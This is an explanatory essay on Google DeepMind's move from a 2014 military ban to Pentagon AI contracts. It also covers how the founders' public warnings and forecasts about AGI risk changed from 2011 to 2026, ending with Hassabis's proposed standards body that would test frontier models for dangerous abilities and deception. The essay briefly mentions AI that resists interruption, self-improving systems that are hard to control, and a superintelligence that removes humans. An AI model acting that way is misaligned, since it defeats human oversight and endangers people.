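In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google adopted a company-wide pledge on AI. According to DatacenterDynamics, it ruled out developing AI for weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and for surveillance that violated international norms. The pledge was narrower than DeepMind's ban because Google could still sell an army software for military purposes such as logistics or cyber defence.

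The difference mattered once DeepMind's work began reaching customers through Google's cloud business. TIME reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter that May asking the company to drop its military contracts.

Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. In its new principles, it promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025), but it did not rule out any category of use. In a blog post explaining the change, Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, called on companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security", as Fortune (2025) quoted them. The 2014 clause was a separate commitment, so removing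 the pledge did not by itself cancel it. But Hassabis, who had once presented a complete military ban as a condition of the sale, was now publicly arguing for work on national security.

Google's military work then became more direct. Using records that The Intercept had sued to obtain, Biddle (2026) described a close relationship between the military and four AI companies, including Google, in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. In April 2026 Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon. On 1 May the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements on the use of AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

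Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had campaigned inside the company against the deal, wrote in Transformer that the deal had no restrictions on use for "killer robots or mass surveillance". Google says it applies oversight to its public-sector work. According to Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Hassabis insisted after the signing that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That may be true of the version adopted in 2025, but it is false of the 2018 version.

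By late 2026 the 2014 ban no longer had any visible effect. Google DeepMind, the merged laboratory, builds Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and Google probably could not supply advanced AI to the Pentagon without using the laboratory's work. Because the clause is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether the two sides cancelled it, let it lapse or decided that it did not cover the merged laboratory.

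Several employees left over the military work. A Google director resigned in June, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power more efficiently through electrical grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that she stopped working the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. The BBC found that other staff had left or were preparing to leave.

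## What the founders said in public about the dangers of AI

Legg made the bluntest public remarks by any DeepMind founder about the dangers of AI more than two years before Google bought the company, and the press repeated them when it covered the sale. During 2014 Hassabis talked mainly about benefits, and the loudest warnings about DeepMind came from Musk, its former investor.

### Legg's interview of 2011

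Legg completed a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008, and he and Hassabis first bonded over a lecture Legg gave the following year. In 2011 Legg answered emailed questions from Alexander Kruel, who was asking experts about the risks of AI and publishing their replies on the discussion site LessWrong. Kruel introduced him as an AI researcher and did not mention DeepMind, then about a year old.

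Kruel interviewed 37 experts to find out when human-level AI would arrive if no catastrophe halted progress, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. Legg expected it sooner than most of them.

| Chance of human-level AI | Legg | Median of experts who gave full answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | by 2018 | by 2025 |
| 50 per cent | by 2028 | by 2035 |
| 90 per cent | by 2050 | by 2070 |

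On 31 December 2011 Legg expressed his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025. If the curve starts at the beginning of 2012, it implies a 10 per cent chance by about 2021, 50 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2036. The middle date is close to the one he gave Kruel, but the last is 14 years earlier, so he was evidently much surer of the middle date than of the early and late ones.

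Kruel also asked how likely it was that badly made AI would cause human extinction. Legg replied that humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but that there was a big difference between extinction within a year of human-level AI and extinction within a million years. For the one-year case he said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Even 5 per cent is a very high chance of everyone dying. Most of Kruel's respondents seem to have found extinction from human-level AI implausible. Legg called AI his number one risk for the century and put an engineered pathogen a close second, though he admitted that he knew little about pathogens.

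He expected the people who built a human-level machine to scale it up well beyond human ability, after which the machine would probably start to improve itself. He did not know how quickly it would improve. Progress might be very fast, or it might stall because each gain required so much more computing power than the last. He considered prolonged human suffering unlikely, because he thought a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so efficiently.

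Legg doubted that researchers could make AGI safe before they understood how it would work. They did not yet agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, and without a concrete idea of the machine, he expected any abstract analysis of its dangers to be "very shaky". One reader objected that researchers could study a class of designs and check that it was safe without building anything. Shortly before he helped found DeepMind, Legg had suggested in an online comment that a parent organisation should back several AGI teams, develop general ideas about safety in the background, and turn to making a particular design safe once one team made serious progress. The plan's weakness is that somebody has to recognise serious progress in time to act on it.

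He thought awareness of the risks was too low, but he also feared that when it rose, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

Kruel's last question was what milestone would put human-level AI within five years. Legg said that we would be getting close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding between them. DeepMind's Atari agent later learned 49 games from the screen, but it did not transfer understanding between them, since the team trained a new network for each game.

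### Old quotations and the sale

These answers were convenient for reporters in January 2014. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* noted that Legg gave journalists far fewer quotes than Hassabis or Suleyman did. The interview was also free to read online, and a reader who missed its date could easily take it for a comment on the sale.

Business Insider also quoted Legg carelessly. It wrote that he thought his team's advances could finish off the human race. It supported this with his sentence about eventual extinction but left out the next one, in which he distinguished between extinction within one year and within a million. Legg was also talking about technology in general, and did not say that DeepMind's work would be the cause.

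### What Hassabis and Musk said in 2014

Hassabis was more optimistic. "AI has huge potential to be amazing for humanity," he told MIT Technology Review for its December profile, which Climateer Invest reposted in part. He expected it to speed up work on disease and other problems where progress was slow. People at Google needed "to be cognizant of" the possible downsides, according to the passage in 9to5Google.

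Musk, by contrast, treated DeepMind as evidence that danger was close. In a television interview in June 2014, he said he had invested in the company to keep an eye on AI, which he thought could have a dangerous outcome, rather than to make a return. In August he called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as Bednar recounted on the science news site redOrbit.

In November Musk went further, in a comment on Edge.org beneath a piece featuring the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He wrote that progress was "close to exponential" and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast it was. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reported that the comment soon disappeared from the site. Musk had meant it to stay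 private, according to SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*.

Musk's testimony is hard to weigh. As an investor he may have seen work that DeepMind had not published, but his stake ended with the sale, ten months before he wrote. He had also tried to buy DeepMind himself and turned against Hassabis after losing to Google, according to *Book review*, an assessment of Mallaby's history of the company. The research that outsiders could read in November 2014 did not show exponential progress towards AGI. It consisted largely of an agent that played seven Atari games and a memory network that copied and sorted random bits.

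Many researchers thought it was far too early for such worries, including the one who told Re/code that the field was a long way from needing an ethics board. Legg told TIME in 2023 that when recruiting, he used to bring up the arrival and risks of AGI to see how people reacted, and that many found the subject "completely bonkers".

Lin and Selinger answered the sceptics in February 2014 by pointing out that AI already controlled airplanes, stock markets and surveillance programs. This was a good argument for having an ethics board at the time, but it has no bearing on whether AGI was ten years away or a hundred, which is what Musk and the sceptics disagreed about.

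### The joint statement and the open letter

The three founders jointly answered Edge's annual question for 2015, which was what people thought about machines that think. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote that they had long argued for taking the safety and ethics of AI seriously. They expected vast benefits if people applied the technology with care. But they warned that some people had become too optimistic about the pace of progress, and that human-level AI was not just around the corner. They said that solving the remaining technical problems would take "a generation of talented researchers" with plenty of computing power.

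The founders saw an advantage in the delay because it would give researchers time to work through the "subtle safety and ethical questions". If a generation means about 25 years, the date would be around 2040. That is within the range Legg gave in 2011 but 12 years after his middle date. He may have changed his mind, or the three may have settled on wording they could all sign. They may also have meant a cohort of researchers rather than a length of time.

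The statement is also evidence of what Suleyman was willing to say publicly at the time. He seems to have pushed harder in private. *Book review* describes him as the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board.

In January 2015 the founders also signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to human survival. The signatories included Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and about half a dozen other Google employees, among them Norvig.

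The founders and the other signatories called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, but they did not promise to pay for it, publish any of their own or slow down. Facebook's LeCun also signed. The letter was mild enough for people who disagreed about the danger to support it, so signing it is weak evidence of how worried the founders were. Their signatures did help make the subject respectable, which mattered to Legg, who had told Kruel that the biggest obstacle to work on AI risk was cultural, not financial.

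### Safety research at DeepMind

Musk also wrote in his deleted comment, reproduced in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, that the leading AI companies had "taken great steps to ensure safety". There is little public evidence of this at DeepMind in 2014. The company announced no safety team that year, and its best-known papers were about making programs more capable. Its ethics board was still not operating in December.

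Signs of a safety effort appeared soon afterwards. Laurent Orseau, one of the Google employees who signed the open letter, had already written theoretical papers on agents that can modify themselves. In 2016 he and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford published a study of how to stop a reinforcement learning agent from learning to resist interruption. In October 2017 DeepMind set up a separate ethics research unit to study questions such as user rights and the economic effects of AI (SiliconANGLE, 2017).

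This sequence fits the plan Legg had sketched before DeepMind existed, which kept safety in the background until the technology advanced. It fits less well with his forecast of a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2018, which gave him reason to start hiring safety researchers in 2014, when he had just gained access to Google's money.

### The forecasts in 2026

Legg told TIME in 2023 that more than two decades earlier he had first given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He still expected AGI around then, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him about why in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. At the end of 2011, Legg had also predicted that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI" that had learned basic vision, sound processing, movement and language, and could solve simple new problems. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022, about three years late. It was a single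 network that played Atari games, captioned images and moved a robot arm, but it did not process sound.

Hassabis has moved much further from what he signed in 2015, when he predicted that the work would take a generation. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay published on 14 July 2026, he wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". By AGI he meant a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, which is at least as demanding as the machine Kruel had asked about. If he is right, Legg's estimate of 2028 will be early by a few years at most.

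The ten years in which Musk had predicted "something seriously dangerous" ended in November 2024. His phrase is too vague to judge exactly, but in July 2026 Hassabis was still describing AI-driven cyber risks as "warning shots", in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He feared that within 18 months open-source models might have those capabilities and more serious biological and nuclear ones. Musk seems to have been right that the danger would grow, but he expected it too soon.

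The hopes in Hassabis's essay resemble those of 2014: new drugs, clean energy and better materials. But his account of the danger is new, and includes cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and the difficulty of controlling systems that improve themselves. In 2015 he and his co-founders had counted on having time to deal with safety. Now he wrote that the field needed "time and space" but had neither, because companies and countries were in an intense race. Legg had warned of such a race in 2011.

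To deal with this, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. He took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. It would work in stages:

1. The body sets benchmarks, and any model that scores above them counts as a frontier model, whether open or closed and whatever its country of origin.
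2. Developers voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous abilities and signs of deception.
3. Once the tests prove reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States.
4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to have a board with an independent majority and to start work before the end of the year. Industry would probably pay most of the cost.

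Critics found the plan too weak for the danger Hassabis described. Because the tests come before release, a company could avoid them by keeping a powerful model for its own use, including to build the next one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, also complained that Hassabis wrote in the essay that experts disagree without explaining that they disagree about whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5 per cent or at least 50. Legg gave Kruel the same two figures in 2011.
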